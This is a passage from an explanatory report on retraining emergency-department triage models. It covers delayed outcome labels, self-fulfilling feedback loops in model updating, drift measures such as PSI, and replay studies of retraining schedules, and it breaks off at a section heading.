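When case numbers are stable and the model trains on a year of records, few cases are still missing an outcome, so the error is small. It grows when most cases are recent, as they are early in an epidemic. In *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015) give the example of an illness whose cases double every two weeks and whose deaths enter the database three weeks after the cases do. Dividing deaths by cases then understates the risk of death by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8.

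*Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Nishiura, Klinkenberg et al., 2009) derives a formula for delays that vary from patient to patient. If cases grow exponentially at a daily rate r, and delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of T days, the share of eventual deaths that has already occurred is 1/(1 + rT). The table applies the same reasoning to the 4% example. It assumes that half of the events become known within three days, half of the rest within the next three, and so on.

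| Training data | Events already known | Learned risk (true risk 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady numbers, past year | 99% | 3.95% |
| Steady numbers, past week only | 50% | 2.0% |
| All cases so far, doubling every 14 days | 82% | 3.3% |
| All cases so far, doubling every 7 days | 70% | 2.8% |
| All cases so far, doubling every 3 days | 50% | 2.0% |

A patient with the new illness could therefore score lower than an equally sick patient with a familiar illness, at a time when staff also know little about the new one. A model trained only on the past week makes the same error even when there is no epidemic.

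Leaving unfinished cases out of the data creates a different bias. In an Ebola example in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, deaths come 9 days after symptoms on average and recoveries after 17, so deaths are overrepresented among finished cases. With cases doubling every 20 days, counting unfinished cases as survivors understates the risk of death by about 24%, while leaving them out overstates it by about 5%. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, several studies that developed mortality models left out patients who were still ill. This is partly why death rates ranged from 8% to 59% in the data behind six sets of models covered by the systematic review *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*.

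Leaving out unfinished cases would greatly overstate the risk for patients sent home. Recovery at home leaves no record, so on day three the only finished cases are the 20 patients with events, which gives an estimated risk of 100%.

### Waiting for a fixed period

The safest way to avoid false negatives is to train only on patients who arrived long enough ago, for example 30 days. In the worked example, all 40 events would then count, provided they reached the hospital's records. However, the model would always be at least a month behind. *DT-GOL* (2026), a paper on learning from delayed labels, describes this mismatch between the past population the model learned from and the present one it must predict for. Waiting also delays the discovery of any harm an update did.

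During an outbreak, waiting also leaves the model very little data to learn from. The next table applies the same delays to an illness whose cases double every week.

| Waiting period | Events known by then | Share of all cases so far that are old enough to use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 50% | 74% |
| 10 days | 90% | 37% |
| 30 days | 99.9% | 5% |

None of the clinical studies discussed here measured how late labels affect a model that keeps retraining, so the measurements below come from other fields. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) tested image classifiers that update continuously. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 20.2% with immediate labels to 11.7% when labels came 100 steps late, and a 10-step delay caused about half of that loss. Another dataset contained yearbook portraits, in which men's appearance changed in the 1970s. Accuracy dipped and soon recovered with immediate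 labels, but with a 100-step delay it stagnated until labels from the new period arrived. Of the results here, this is the closest parallel to the appearance of a new illness. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a paper on fraud detection, reports that in research on data streams, a delay of 1,000 cases also caused a marked drop in performance for two learning methods. These delays cannot be converted into days in an emergency department, where the mix of patients may change much more slowly in ordinary times.

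A hospital can use its own records to choose a waiting period. It can take patients from a year ago, whose outcomes should mostly be known by now, and count what share of the events it had learned of after 3, 10 and 30 days. That share will differ by outcome. The waiting period must also apply to every patient. If the software trains on events as soon as they arrive but waits a month to train on patients without events, an illness with rising case numbers will look more dangerous than it is, as in the Ebola example.

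### Modelling the delay

Online advertisers face a similar problem, because a customer may click today and buy next week. They can't wait for every purchase before updating their models, so researchers in that field have developed ways to model the delay. These methods jointly estimate the probability that a purchase will ever happen and how long it will take.

Let p(x) be the probability that a patient with features x will ever have a recorded event. Let f(d | x) be the probability density of a delay of d days, and S(e | x) the probability that an event takes longer than e days to appear. A patient whose event appeared after dᵢ days contributes p(xᵢ)f(dᵢ | xᵢ) to the likelihood. A patient with no event after eᵢ days either will never have one or has one still to come, which together have probability 1 − p(xᵢ) + p(xᵢ)S(eᵢ | xᵢ). The full likelihood is the product over all patients:

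L = ∏ (event known) p(xᵢ)f(dᵢ | xᵢ) × ∏ (no event yet) [1 − p(xᵢ) + p(xᵢ)S(eᵢ | xᵢ)]

In the worked example, S is 0.5 on day three. If all patients have the same risk p, the part of the likelihood that depends on p is p²⁰ × (1 − 0.5p)⁹⁸⁰, which is largest at p = 0.04, the true risk. The method also uses the fact that a patient has had no event so far, which *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) points out is informative in itself. With these delays, a patient with no event after ten days has a remaining risk of about 0.4%.

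The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the delay. If a new illness develops more slowly, so that only 10 of the 40 events appear by day three, the same calculation gives 2%. Estimating the delay during an outbreak is hard because the quickest deaths appear first. *Estimating the infection and case fatality ratio for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* gives a mean time from hospital admission to death of 8.6 days in early data from Wuhan, which rises to 13 days when corrected for this bias.

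The distribution of delays matters too. Many of these models assume it is exponential, including one described in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019). An exponential curve fitted to the 52% of return visits that came within two days would predict more than 97% by day ten, but the actual figure was 76%. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) does not assume a particular distribution. With either approach, a hospital has to build and maintain a second model, and it still can't recover events that never reach its records. If 10 of the 40 patients with events go to another hospital, the estimate will approach 3%.

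### Weighting recent cases

A simpler correction counts each patient as a fraction, equal to the share of outcomes that should have arrived by then. On day three the 1,000 patients count as 500, and 20/500 is 4%. Nishiura and colleagues tested this kind of correction on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, where 17.2% of confirmed patients eventually died. Using data up to 27 March, early in the outbreak, they estimated 18.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.5% to 28.1%. Estimates from the first days were too high.

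Training a model on individual patients requires a weight for each one. In the example, each known event gets a weight of 2 and each patient without an event gets about 0.98, so the weighted totals are 40 and 960. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) describes how to estimate such weights from older data. The method sets an artificial earlier deadline, hides every outcome that arrived after it, and trains a model to predict which cases had an outcome hidden.

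Weighting makes the model's updates noisier. Only about 21% of the events among patients who arrived yesterday have appeared, so each observed event counts almost five times, and one or two chance events can shift the model noticeably. Weighting also relies on past delays, so it fails in the same way as the delay model when a new illness progresses more slowly.

### Combining short periods of follow-up

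The closest clinical work concerns survival after a cancer diagnosis. Analysts cannot yet measure ten-year survival in patients diagnosed three years ago, so ordinary recalibration has to wait. *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* describes a method that shortens this wait. Analysts estimate the effects of age and other features from all the data, then re-estimate the underlying risk from recent follow-up only. They use patients diagnosed last year to estimate risk in the first year after diagnosis, patients diagnosed five years ago to estimate risk in the fifth, and so on. In that study, models that did not account for improvements in survival overestimated the risk for newer patients.

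A hospital could estimate the risk of death within 30 days in the same way, using yesterday's arrivals to estimate the risk on day 1 and arrivals from two weeks ago to estimate the risk on day 14. This estimate uses fewer patients and assumes that today's arrivals will fare as the earlier ones did at each later stage. It also assumes that each feature affects risk as it did before, so it would not show that a new illness endangers a different kind of patient.

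### Using a faster outcome

A hospital can also train on an outcome that arrives sooner. The Norwegian researchers took a similar approach to surveillance, counting admitted patients with a positive test for covid-19, influenza or respiratory syncytial virus instead of waiting for a diagnosis code. Half of the test results arrived within two days, whereas diagnosis codes took a median of five. The researchers found cases earlier, but the early counts included some patients who later left hospital without a matching diagnosis.

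For triage, admission is the obvious fast outcome, but it has all the weaknesses of a proxy label. It is least informative about the patients for whom delayed outcomes matter most, those who go straight home. They get an admission label of 0 that same day, and it stays 0 for that visit even if they die a week later.

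## How a model's own decisions change the outcomes it learns from

An outcome label can mislead an updating model even when it arrives on time and matches the patient's record, because the model may have helped cause that outcome. A triage score affects who waits, and waiting affects patients' outcomes, which are then used to update the model. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. *Naive updating* means retraining on such outcomes as if the earlier model had not influenced them.

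A model's warnings can distort the labels it learns from in opposite directions. When a correct warning leads staff to prevent the outcome, the patient's record looks like that of someone who was never in danger. A false warning can also cause the outcome it predicted, which makes the warning look correct.

### When success hides risk

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) uses influenza vaccination as a simple example. The risk is high in an unvaccinated population, so health authorities vaccinate widely. Few people then fall ill, and an analyst who looked only at the new figures might conclude that nobody needs the vaccine.

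Liley and colleagues turn this into a general model of repeated retraining. They divide the features that determine a patient's outcome into three kinds. The model's inputs include features staff cannot change, such as age, and features they can change, such as medication. The third kind is hidden from the model, though staff may still affect it. The function f turns all these features into a risk. Before any score is in use, the risk for patients with the same inputs is f averaged over the hidden features. The first score, ρ₀, estimates that risk.

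Staff then act on the score, and they do more for patients with higher scores. The next version of the model learns the risk that remains after they have acted:

ρₑ = h(ρₑ₋₁), where h(z) = E[f(xˢ, gᵃ(z, xᵃ), gˡ(z, Xˡ))]

Here ρₑ is the score learned in period e, xˢ are the fixed features, xᵃ the visible changeable ones and Xˡ the hidden ones. The functions gᵃ and gˡ describe how staff change xᵃ and Xˡ in response to a score of z, and E averages over the hidden features. So h(z) is the risk that remains for similar patients after staff respond to a score of z. A higher score brings more care, which lowers the risk, so h falls as z rises. A high score in one period therefore leads to a low score in the next, and vice versa.

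Exactly one score, z₀, satisfies h(z₀) = z₀. It equals the risk that remains after staff act on it, so retraining leaves it unchanged. If the slope of h at z₀ is below −1, each retraining pushes nearby scores further away, and they end up alternating between two values. If the slope stays between 0 and a fixed value above −1 over a range that the scores never leave, each retraining brings the score closer to z₀. That happens if a small change in score changes care only a little, and that change in care changes risk only a little. It can also happen if one of these effects is large, provided the other is small enough to offset it. Liley and colleagues give an example in which staff barely alter the patient's features, but risk is so sensitive to those features that the scores never settle.

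Both cases can occur when h is linear. If h(z) = 0.4 − 0.5z, the scores run 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.25, 0.275 and so on, converging to about 0.267. If care is twice as responsive, so that h(z) = 0.4 − z, the scores alternate between 0.4 and 0 forever.

Scores that have settled can still be unsafe. In the straight-line example, the score settles at 0.267, but a patient whom staff left to wait would have a risk of 0.4. Settled scores may also fail to direct care to where it does the most good. Liley and colleagues show this with two equally common kinds of patient and a fixed amount of effort to divide between them. When staff followed the settled scores, 42.8% of patients had the bad outcome, compared with 42.3% when staff spent all the effort on the higher-risk patients. The difference is small, but further retraining would not remove it.

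### A group that alternates between priority and waiting

Triage levels are set by cut-offs, so care changes abruptly when a score crosses one. Suppose similar patients each have a 0.4 risk of serious harm if they wait and a 0.1 risk if they get priority care. The department gives priority to anyone with a score of 0.2 or more. The first model learns from a period when all of these patients waited, so it correctly gives them a score of 0.4. The table shows the results of two ways of retraining it.

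| Period | Score from latest period only | Care | Score from all periods so far | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Priority | 0.40 | Priority |
| 2 | 0.10 | Waits | 0.25 | Priority |
| 3 | 0.40 | Priority | 0.20 | Priority |
| 4 | 0.10 | Waits | 0.175 | Waits |
| 5 | 0.40 | Priority | 0.22 | Priority |
| 6 | 0.10 | Waits | 0.20 | Priority |
| 7 | 0.40 | Priority | 0.186 | Waits |

If the model is retrained only on data from the latest period, the group alternates between getting priority and waiting. Each switch to waiting follows a period in which the model worked well.

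Retraining on all periods makes the score steadier but does not solve the problem. The average harm rate stays near the cut-off of 0.2 because it rises whenever the group waits and falls whenever the group gets priority. If the group waits in a share w of periods, then 0.4w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.2, so w is one-third. With 1,000 such patients in each period, an average of 200 come to harm, compared with 250 under retraining on the latest period and 100 if the group always had priority. The model would still pass a calibration check over many periods, since it predicts a risk of about 0.2 and about 20% of the patients come to harm.

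The theorem of Liley and colleagues assumes that h is smooth, so it does not cover this example, which is a limiting case. With a cut-off, h drops from 0.4 to 0.1 at a score of 0.2, so there is no value at which the score could settle. A smooth but very steep response would produce similar alternation. Liley and colleagues leave the general effect of training on accumulated data as an open problem, so the one-third applies only to the numbers in this example.

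The pattern would also be less clear in a real department, where nurses may not act on every warning. If they gave priority to only half of the flagged patients, the group's average risk would be 0.25, so its score would stay above the cut-off and the model would keep flagging it. With these numbers, the group loses its flag only when nurses act on more than two-thirds of the warnings. This loop is therefore more likely to affect a tool that works well and that staff trust than one they often ignore.

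Some patients keep their priority despite the loop. If a group's risk is 0.9 without priority care and 0.5 with it, the group's score never falls below the 0.2 cut-off, so it always keeps its priority. Patients lose priority if their risk is above the cut-off without priority care and below it with priority care, and these patients are among those a triage tool can help most.

Naive updating can also make a better method look worse. In another example, Liley and colleagues compare a crude model that gives only two possible scores with a logistic regression. When nobody acted on the scores, the crude model's average error was 0.124 and the regression's was 0.056. When staff acted on the crude model's scores and the regression was trained on the resulting records, its average error was 0.197. A hospital that saw those results might keep the crude model, even though the training data caused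 the regression's larger error.

### When errors confirm themselves

False alarms cause a different problem if they change the patient's care. In intensive care, a model may wrongly predict that a patient will die. If doctors believe it and replace treatment with comfort care, the patient may die, and the database then contains a death that seems to confirm the prediction. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this loop in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died.

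Each simulation started with a model trained on part of the data and repeated these steps for each new batch of patients:

1. The model predicts whether each patient will die.
2. If it predicts death for a patient who in fact survived, the simulation changes the label to "died", with a probability equal to the doctors' trust in the model. At full trust, every false alarm becomes a death.
3. The model updates on the altered labels.
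4. The software resets the cut-off to bring the false positive rate back to a chosen value, usually 20%, as measured on the original training data and the altered new data together.

In this simulation, a false negative, where the model wrongly predicts survival, never changes a label. Adam and colleagues reason that a patient who will die whatever doctors do still dies after such a prediction.

Step 4 is less of a safeguard than it looks, because it measures false positives against labels that the false positives have altered. In a simplified case, 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with normal care, and the model wrongly flags 180 of them (20%). If all 180 die, the records show no false alarms. To get back to a 20% rate among the 720 recorded survivors, the software lowers the cut-off until it flags another 144. In the next batch, the model flags 324 of the 900 patients who would have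 survived, a true false positive rate of 36%. After another reset, the rate is 49%. This calculation uses only the latest batch and keeps the ranking of patients fixed. Including the original data, as the simulation did, slows the growth. In the simulations, the rate grew even faster when the cut-off was left alone.

With logistic regression and randomly ordered records, the false positive rate kept rising and calibration worsened, while AUROC stayed level. AUROC depends only on the order of patients' scores, and the altered labels raised many scores but left their order roughly the same. But when Adam and colleagues used random forests and kept the records in time order, the updated model's AUROC fell below that of a model trained on the first two years and never updated. Without the feedback, updating had given much better results than leaving the model alone.

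How much the false positive rate rose also depended on the update method. It rose most with a single gradient step on the newest batch, and refitting the model to the past year alone was also among the worst methods. It rose least when updates used all the data, including records from before the model came into use, because those records contained no altered labels. This conflicts with advice from earlier research on the same hospital's data, in which refitting to the past year coped best with a change of computer system. Recent data help a model adapt to outside changes, but they also contain the largest share of labels that the model has affected.

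Simulated doctors who relied less on the model slowed the growth in false positives. In some simulations, the doctors' trust also fell automatically as the model's false positive rate on the original data rose. This helped with XGBoost models but not with random forests. The random forest's cut-off rose quickly during updating, which reduced its false positives on the original data, so the doctors trusted it more while it was getting worse on new patients. Staff who judge a tool by its performance on an old test set could make the same mistake.

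### What speeds up the growth of errors

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports a second set of simulations, which used a similar set of intensive care records to find out which design choices matter. The paper uses *error amplification* only for wrong predictions that become labels, and treats warnings that prevent the outcome as a separate problem.

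One of the choices was the cut-off, which developers often set to maximise the F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. On the intensive care data, this produced a false positive rate of 0.19. A different cut-off kept the rate at 0.09 but gave a slightly lower initial F1 score. After 2002 in the simulated sequence, the model with fewer false alarms had the better AUROC on average. For a neural network with four hidden layers, it also finished with the better F1 score, even though the other cut-off was reset at every update to maximise F1.

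When the initial false positive rate was 0.2, logistic regression, a simpler model, deteriorated far less than deep neural networks, which are complex enough to fit individual wrong labels. At a rate of 0.1 there was no clear difference. Without error amplification, the four-layer network eventually outperformed logistic regression, so a developer who compared the two on clean historical data could easily choose the one more likely to fail in use. Standard techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely reduced the damage considerably.

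The simulations also varied the chance that a wrong prediction would become a label, which is below 100% if staff ignore some predictions or if following them does not always cause the outcome. One model had a false positive rate of 0.2, and half of its errors became labels. Another had a rate of 0.1, and all of its errors became labels. Both put about the same number of wrong labels into their first update, but the first model deteriorated less. Adam and colleagues explain that random corrections removed errors across the whole range of scores, while a stricter cut-off removed only errors close to the cut-off. Nurses who catch errors independently may therefore protect future versions more than a stricter cut-off would. However, real nurses do not correct errors at random, and they are probably most likely to accept the most plausible ones.

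Update frequency made no significant difference when the model kept all its old data. When it kept only a moving window of recent cases, frequent updates did more damage because records from before the model was in use soon dropped out of the window.

When a model trains partly on its own outputs, such as photographs it has labelled, its errors can stay within a limit. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) prove that the total bias cannot exceed δ × (m + k)/m, where δ is the most bias that a single round of training can add, m is the number of new cases with independent labels in each round, and k is the number labelled by the model. If half of the new labels are independent, the limit is twice δ, and if one in ten is, the limit is ten times δ. The proof assumes that the mix of cases does not change. In triage, some labels are almost independent of the score, since a patient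 in cardiac arrest needs critical care whatever the software recommends. There may be few independent labels for patients near a cut-off, and the limit would then be very large.

### Simulations in which warnings save lives

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) criticize Adam and colleagues' worst case, in which staff follow every false alarm and the patient always dies, as unrealistic. They mainly simulate the opposite effect, in which correct warnings prevent the outcome. The study covered 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston, according to Mount Sinai's news release *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* The release describes the version that appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023, but the figures below come from the 2022 preprint, which had not been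 peer reviewed.

In one of the three simulated situations, a hospital repeatedly retrained a model that predicted death after admission to intensive care. After each update, the software set the cut-off so that the model caught 90% of deaths. In the mildest version, only 5% of correct warnings led staff to save the patient. Even so, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after a single retraining, and the false positive rate rose from 56% to 73%, or about 150 more false alarms for every 900 survivors. Averaged over all the retrainings, the false positive rate was 40% with no feedback, 52% in the mildest version, and 59% when half of the correct warnings saved a life. Most of the decline in performance came within the first two or three updates, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

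These falls are large for so few changed labels, and prevention may not be the only cause. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly classified as safe would die of neglect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die. If the model flags 90 of them and 5% of those warnings prevent a death, the records show four or five fewer deaths. With a false positive rate of 56%, the model correctly classifies 396 patients as safe, and about four of them die of neglect. Neglect could therefore account for almost half of the changed labels in the mildest version of the simulation.

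In another situation, the hospital used a model to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to death, and later built a new model to predict death. The new model's training data included 1,074 deaths, of which 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. Using the earlier model prevented some kidney injuries and therefore some deaths, which changed the death labels even though that model was designed to predict only kidney injury.

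| Correct kidney warnings that prevented the injury | Death labels changed | False positive rate of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37% |
| 5% | 18 | 42% |
| 50% | 185 | 46% |

AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.83 at most. An emergency department could face the same problem if a sepsis alert elsewhere in the hospital changed the outcomes its triage model trains on, and checking only the triage model's influence on those outcomes would not detect it.

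In the remaining situation, two models scored the same patients at the same time, one for kidney injury and one for death, and neither was retrained. When staff acted on one model's warning, the patient's condition changed and the other model's prediction no longer applied. If staff acted on 10% of correct warnings, 118 of the 23,053 kidney predictions and 141 of the 23,053 death predictions became invalid. If they acted on 75%, these numbers rose to 5,841 and 6,962. The share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death. In triage, a score calculated on arrival could go out of date in the same way once a nurse gave oxygen or fluids.

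### Accurate predictions that do harm

A model can also harm patients without losing any accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which using a model makes outcomes worse for a group of patients. Because the worse outcomes agree with the model's predictions, it still separates high-risk from low-risk patients well.

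Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 frail and 1,000 robust patients in intensive care, and 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the robust ones die. A model learns these risks correctly. The hospital then saves beds by refusing intensive care to anyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Without intensive care, 90% of frail patients die.

| | Before the policy | After the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among frail patients | 600 | 900 |
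| Deaths among robust patients | 200 | 200 |
| AUROC of the unchanged model | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The policy causes 300 more deaths, yet the model's AUROC rises. The problem does show up in calibration, because the model predicts a 60% risk of death for frail patients and 90% of them die. This gap stays visible if the model is locked, and someone may ask about it. But if the model retrains itself, it learns to predict 90% and the gap disappears. The higher score also makes treating frail patients look even more futile.

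Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it is useless for deciding treatment, because its use cannot have changed the outcomes it predicts. So a change in calibration after introduction may mean that the model is helping, harming or out of date. Software that automatically corrects every such change treats all three cases alike. A small measured error can also mislead. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) proves that under certain conditions a repeatedly retrained model's errors shrink towards zero because the data come to match its predictions.

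### Both loops in an emergency department

A triage model's decisions could hide risk for some patients and labels while seeming to confirm the model's errors for others. These effects depend largely on whether the consequences of a decision appear in the hospital's records.

| Model's decision | What may happen | Label | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct high priority | Prompt treatment prevents collapse | Critical care: 0 | Similar patients score too low |
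| Needless high priority | A cautious doctor keeps the patient overnight | Admission: 1 | Similar patients score too high |
| Mistaken low priority | The patient collapses in the waiting room | Critical care: 1 | Scores rise, after harm to the patient |
| Mistaken low priority | Nobody orders the test, and the patient goes home | Diagnosis: 0 | Similar patients still score too low |

Giving a patient needlessly high priority can easily cause an admission, which then serves as the label for that decision. A patient at level 2 gets a bed, a monitor and blood tests, one of which may be slightly abnormal. The doctor can see the triage level and may feel less comfortable sending the patient home. This error can become a label without anyone being harmed, whereas in Adam and colleagues' simulation the patient had to die.

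The recursion of Liley and colleagues can also describe this case, but h now rises with the score. Suppose that doctors would admit 30% of a group of patients if they saw no score, and that each 10-point rise in the score increases admissions by 4 points. Then h(z) = 0.3 + 0.4z, and retraining produces scores of 0.3, 0.42, 0.468 and so on, rising toward 0.5. At 0.5, the model correctly predicts that doctors will admit half of the patients, but two-fifths of those admissions happen only because of the score. If each 10-point rise in the score increased admissions by 10 points or more, the score would climb until it reached 1.

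Updating may correct mistakenly low scores for conditions that worsen visibly within hours, but preserve them for conditions that stay hidden until the patient has left. The 74-year-old woman who deteriorated in the queue was labelled positive, and her case would raise the scores of similar patients. But a man with mild chest pain at level 4 may never have the blood test that would reveal a heart attack. Because of the selective testing described earlier, he would then be labelled negative.

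Several assumptions of the intensive care simulations do not carry over:

- Adam and colleagues let only false positives change labels, but in triage false negatives can do so too.
- The simulated models used 12 to 48 hours of measurements, while a triage model has a few minutes' worth and will probably make more errors.
- The simulations by Vaid and colleagues assume that acting on a warning can prevent death. For many emergency patients, being seen an hour earlier makes no difference to the outcome, so success would hide risk mainly in conditions where time matters, such as sepsis or a severe allergic reaction.
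- Serious outcomes are rarer in triage, which makes false labels more damaging.

A triage model's false alarms can add false labels to the data it learns from. Suppose 30 of 1,000 arriving patients need critical care and the model has a false positive rate of 10%. It wrongly flags 97 of the other 970. Even if only one in ten of those 97 is admitted to critical care as a precaution, about ten patients are wrongly labeled as having needed it. Added to the 30 true labels, they make a quarter of the positive labels wrong. The overall false positive rate would still look acceptable.

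Vaid and colleagues point out that a model that predicts whether a disease is already present is safe from this effect, because treatment cannot change what the patient had on arrival. A triage model could do this by predicting, for example, whether a heart attack began before the patient came in. But the hospital would still have to test patients whom the model had ranked as low risk, and if the model affected who was treated first, it would still disturb the data for any later model that predicts outcomes.

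Studies in real hospitals cover only parts of either loop. The Yale study of TriageGO suggests that scores can change how soon patients get critical care, but nobody has reported retraining the tool on those patients' outcomes. None of the clinical studies discussed here followed a model in use through repeated updates to see whether its own influence made it worse. For a real case of error amplification, Adam and colleagues cite an analysis of the property website Zillow, which found that the site's price estimates amplified errors in the housing market, particularly by pushing up prices when the estimates were too high.

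There is better evidence that treatment can hide risk in hospital records even when no model is involved. Adam and colleagues mention a model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The usual explanation is that hospitals recognised the danger and treated these patients more intensively. A triage tool that relied on the model's scores would have moved them down the queue.

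## Changing patients and services: the case for retraining and its hazards

A hospital can avoid feedback loops by locking its triage model, but the locked model will go on applying what it learned from earlier years as patients and hospitals change. Two studies from Western Australia measured the resulting loss of accuracy, which was large enough to make a strong case for retraining. However, retraining can also discard useful knowledge, adapt the model to a passing event as if it were lasting, and reorder patients whose condition has not changed.

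### Two kinds of drift

*Covariate drift* is a change in who arrives. In symbols, the distribution of patient features, P(x), shifts. *Concept drift* is a change in how features relate to outcomes, P(y | x), so that the same patient now has a different chance of the outcome. Four events in an emergency department show the difference:

- A walk-in clinic nearby closes, and more people arrive with coughs and sprains. Each person's risk is what it always was, so this is covariate drift.
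- The hospital starts sending patients with small blood clots home with tablets. The same patients arrive but fewer are admitted, which is concept drift.
- A new infection spreads. More breathless patients arrive, and breathlessness now carries a different risk, so both kinds occur together.
- New record software replaces the list of complaints. The patients are the same, but their data look different, and an old code may now cover a different group of people.

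Covariate drift, a change in the mix of patients, can leave every prediction correct. For example, a model that has learned from thousands of sprained ankles can still score them accurately when more arrive. Covariate drift does harm when the new patients are of a kind the model handles badly. Concept drift, a change in how patients' characteristics relate to their outcomes, makes predictions wrong even for familiar kinds of patients.

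### Measuring a change in patients

A common measure of covariate drift, the population stability index (PSI), comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether new customers resemble those in a model's training data. It compares the share of people in each category then and now:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of visits in category j when developers built the model, and Pⱼ is the share today. Suppose injuries made up 40% of visits in the training data, breathing problems 20% and everything else 40%, and the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is then (−0.10 × ln 0.75) + (0.10 × ln 1.5) + 0, or about 0.07.

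du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the usual rule of thumb. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. By this rule, the department in the example has not changed substantially, although its share of breathing problems has risen by half. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper cut-off at 0.2 instead.

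du Pisanie and colleagues criticise fixed cut-offs because the index also depends on the number of people and the number of categories. If a hospital compared one day's 150 patients across 20 equally common complaints, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.13. Over a quarter with 19,000 patients, chance would produce about 0.001. The index also becomes infinite if a category appears that did not exist before, which is what happens when a hospital adds a code for a new disease. And because it looks only at inputs, it cannot detect concept drift at all.

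### Replaying the records of two hospitals

The first Western Australian study used the general hospital's 589,310 visits described earlier. Williams and colleagues trained a model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017, using XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They then simulated using it to forecast admissions over the next six years, one quarter at a time. They left one version unchanged and retrained two others, one every three months and one every six, on all the data collected up to that point.

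Each day's bed forecast is the sum of its patients' predicted risks, so three patients with risks of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 give a forecast of 1.2 beds. The daily bed error is the gap between this forecast and the number of patients admitted. The table gives averages for 2018 to 2023. The paper's abstract swaps the bed errors of the two retrained models. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted risks and observed rates among patients with similar predictions.

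| | Never retrained | Every six months | Every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily bed error | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |

The hospital admitted about 62 patients a day in those years, so retraining cut the error from about 12% of admissions to about 7%. The two retrained models did not differ significantly.

The mix of presenting complaints had a PSI above 0.25 in all but one quarter. The time since a patient's last emergency visit also drifted strongly after 2020, as people came back more often. Age drifted little, with a PSI below 0.02, though the average patient was 1.7 years older by the end. The largest deterioration came in the first quarter of 2022, during the state's first major wave of covid-19.

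The second study tested more schedules. It used 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital between July 2018 and June 2024, the first year for training and the other five for the replay. The model combined several methods and also used the nurses' free-text notes.

| Retraining | Daily bed error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 | 0.843 |
| Fortnightly | 2.61 | 0.843 |
| Monthly | 2.73 | 0.844 |
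| Every two months | 2.88 | 0.841 |
| Every three months | 3.69 | 0.842 |
| Every six months | 3.53 | 0.840 |
| Yearly | 4.08 | 0.837 |
| Every two years | 3.94 | 0.831 |
| Every three years | 5.86 | 0.843 |
| Never | 7.69 | 0.822 |

The hospital admitted about 38 children a day, so the unchanged model's predictions were off by an average of about a fifth of a day's admissions. Its error grew from 2.73 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, while the weekly model's error fell from 2.47 to 1.78. After 2022 the unchanged model increasingly underpredicted admissions among the children it rated higher-risk.

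Williams and colleagues recommend retraining at least monthly, because the monthly and fortnightly schedules were not significantly worse than the weekly one. That is reasonable, but the main paper doesn't specify how large a difference would matter, so it doesn't establish that the three schedules are equivalent. The errors also don't rise steadily as retraining becomes less frequent. When a model is updated only a few times in five years, its error probably depends largely on whether an update falls just before or just after a change in patients or services.

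The two hospitals' errors are hard to compare. The children's study averages the size of each error. The general hospital's error in the training data was only 0.035 beds, far smaller than chance would normally allow on a single day, so over- and under-predictions on different days probably cancelled out.

The studies also don't identify one best retraining interval. At the general hospital, updating every three months was no better than every six, perhaps because the model kept all data since 2016. By 2023, each new quarter made up less than 4% of its training data, too little to change much. Bed errors rose over the six years even with retraining, and Williams and colleagues suggest that large recent shifts were underrepresented in the accumulated data. At the children's hospital, the weekly model had its worst quarter in mid-2021, when the number of visits varied most from day to day and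 the error reached 5.01 beds. More frequent retraining might not have helped.

### Why AUROC hid much of the decline

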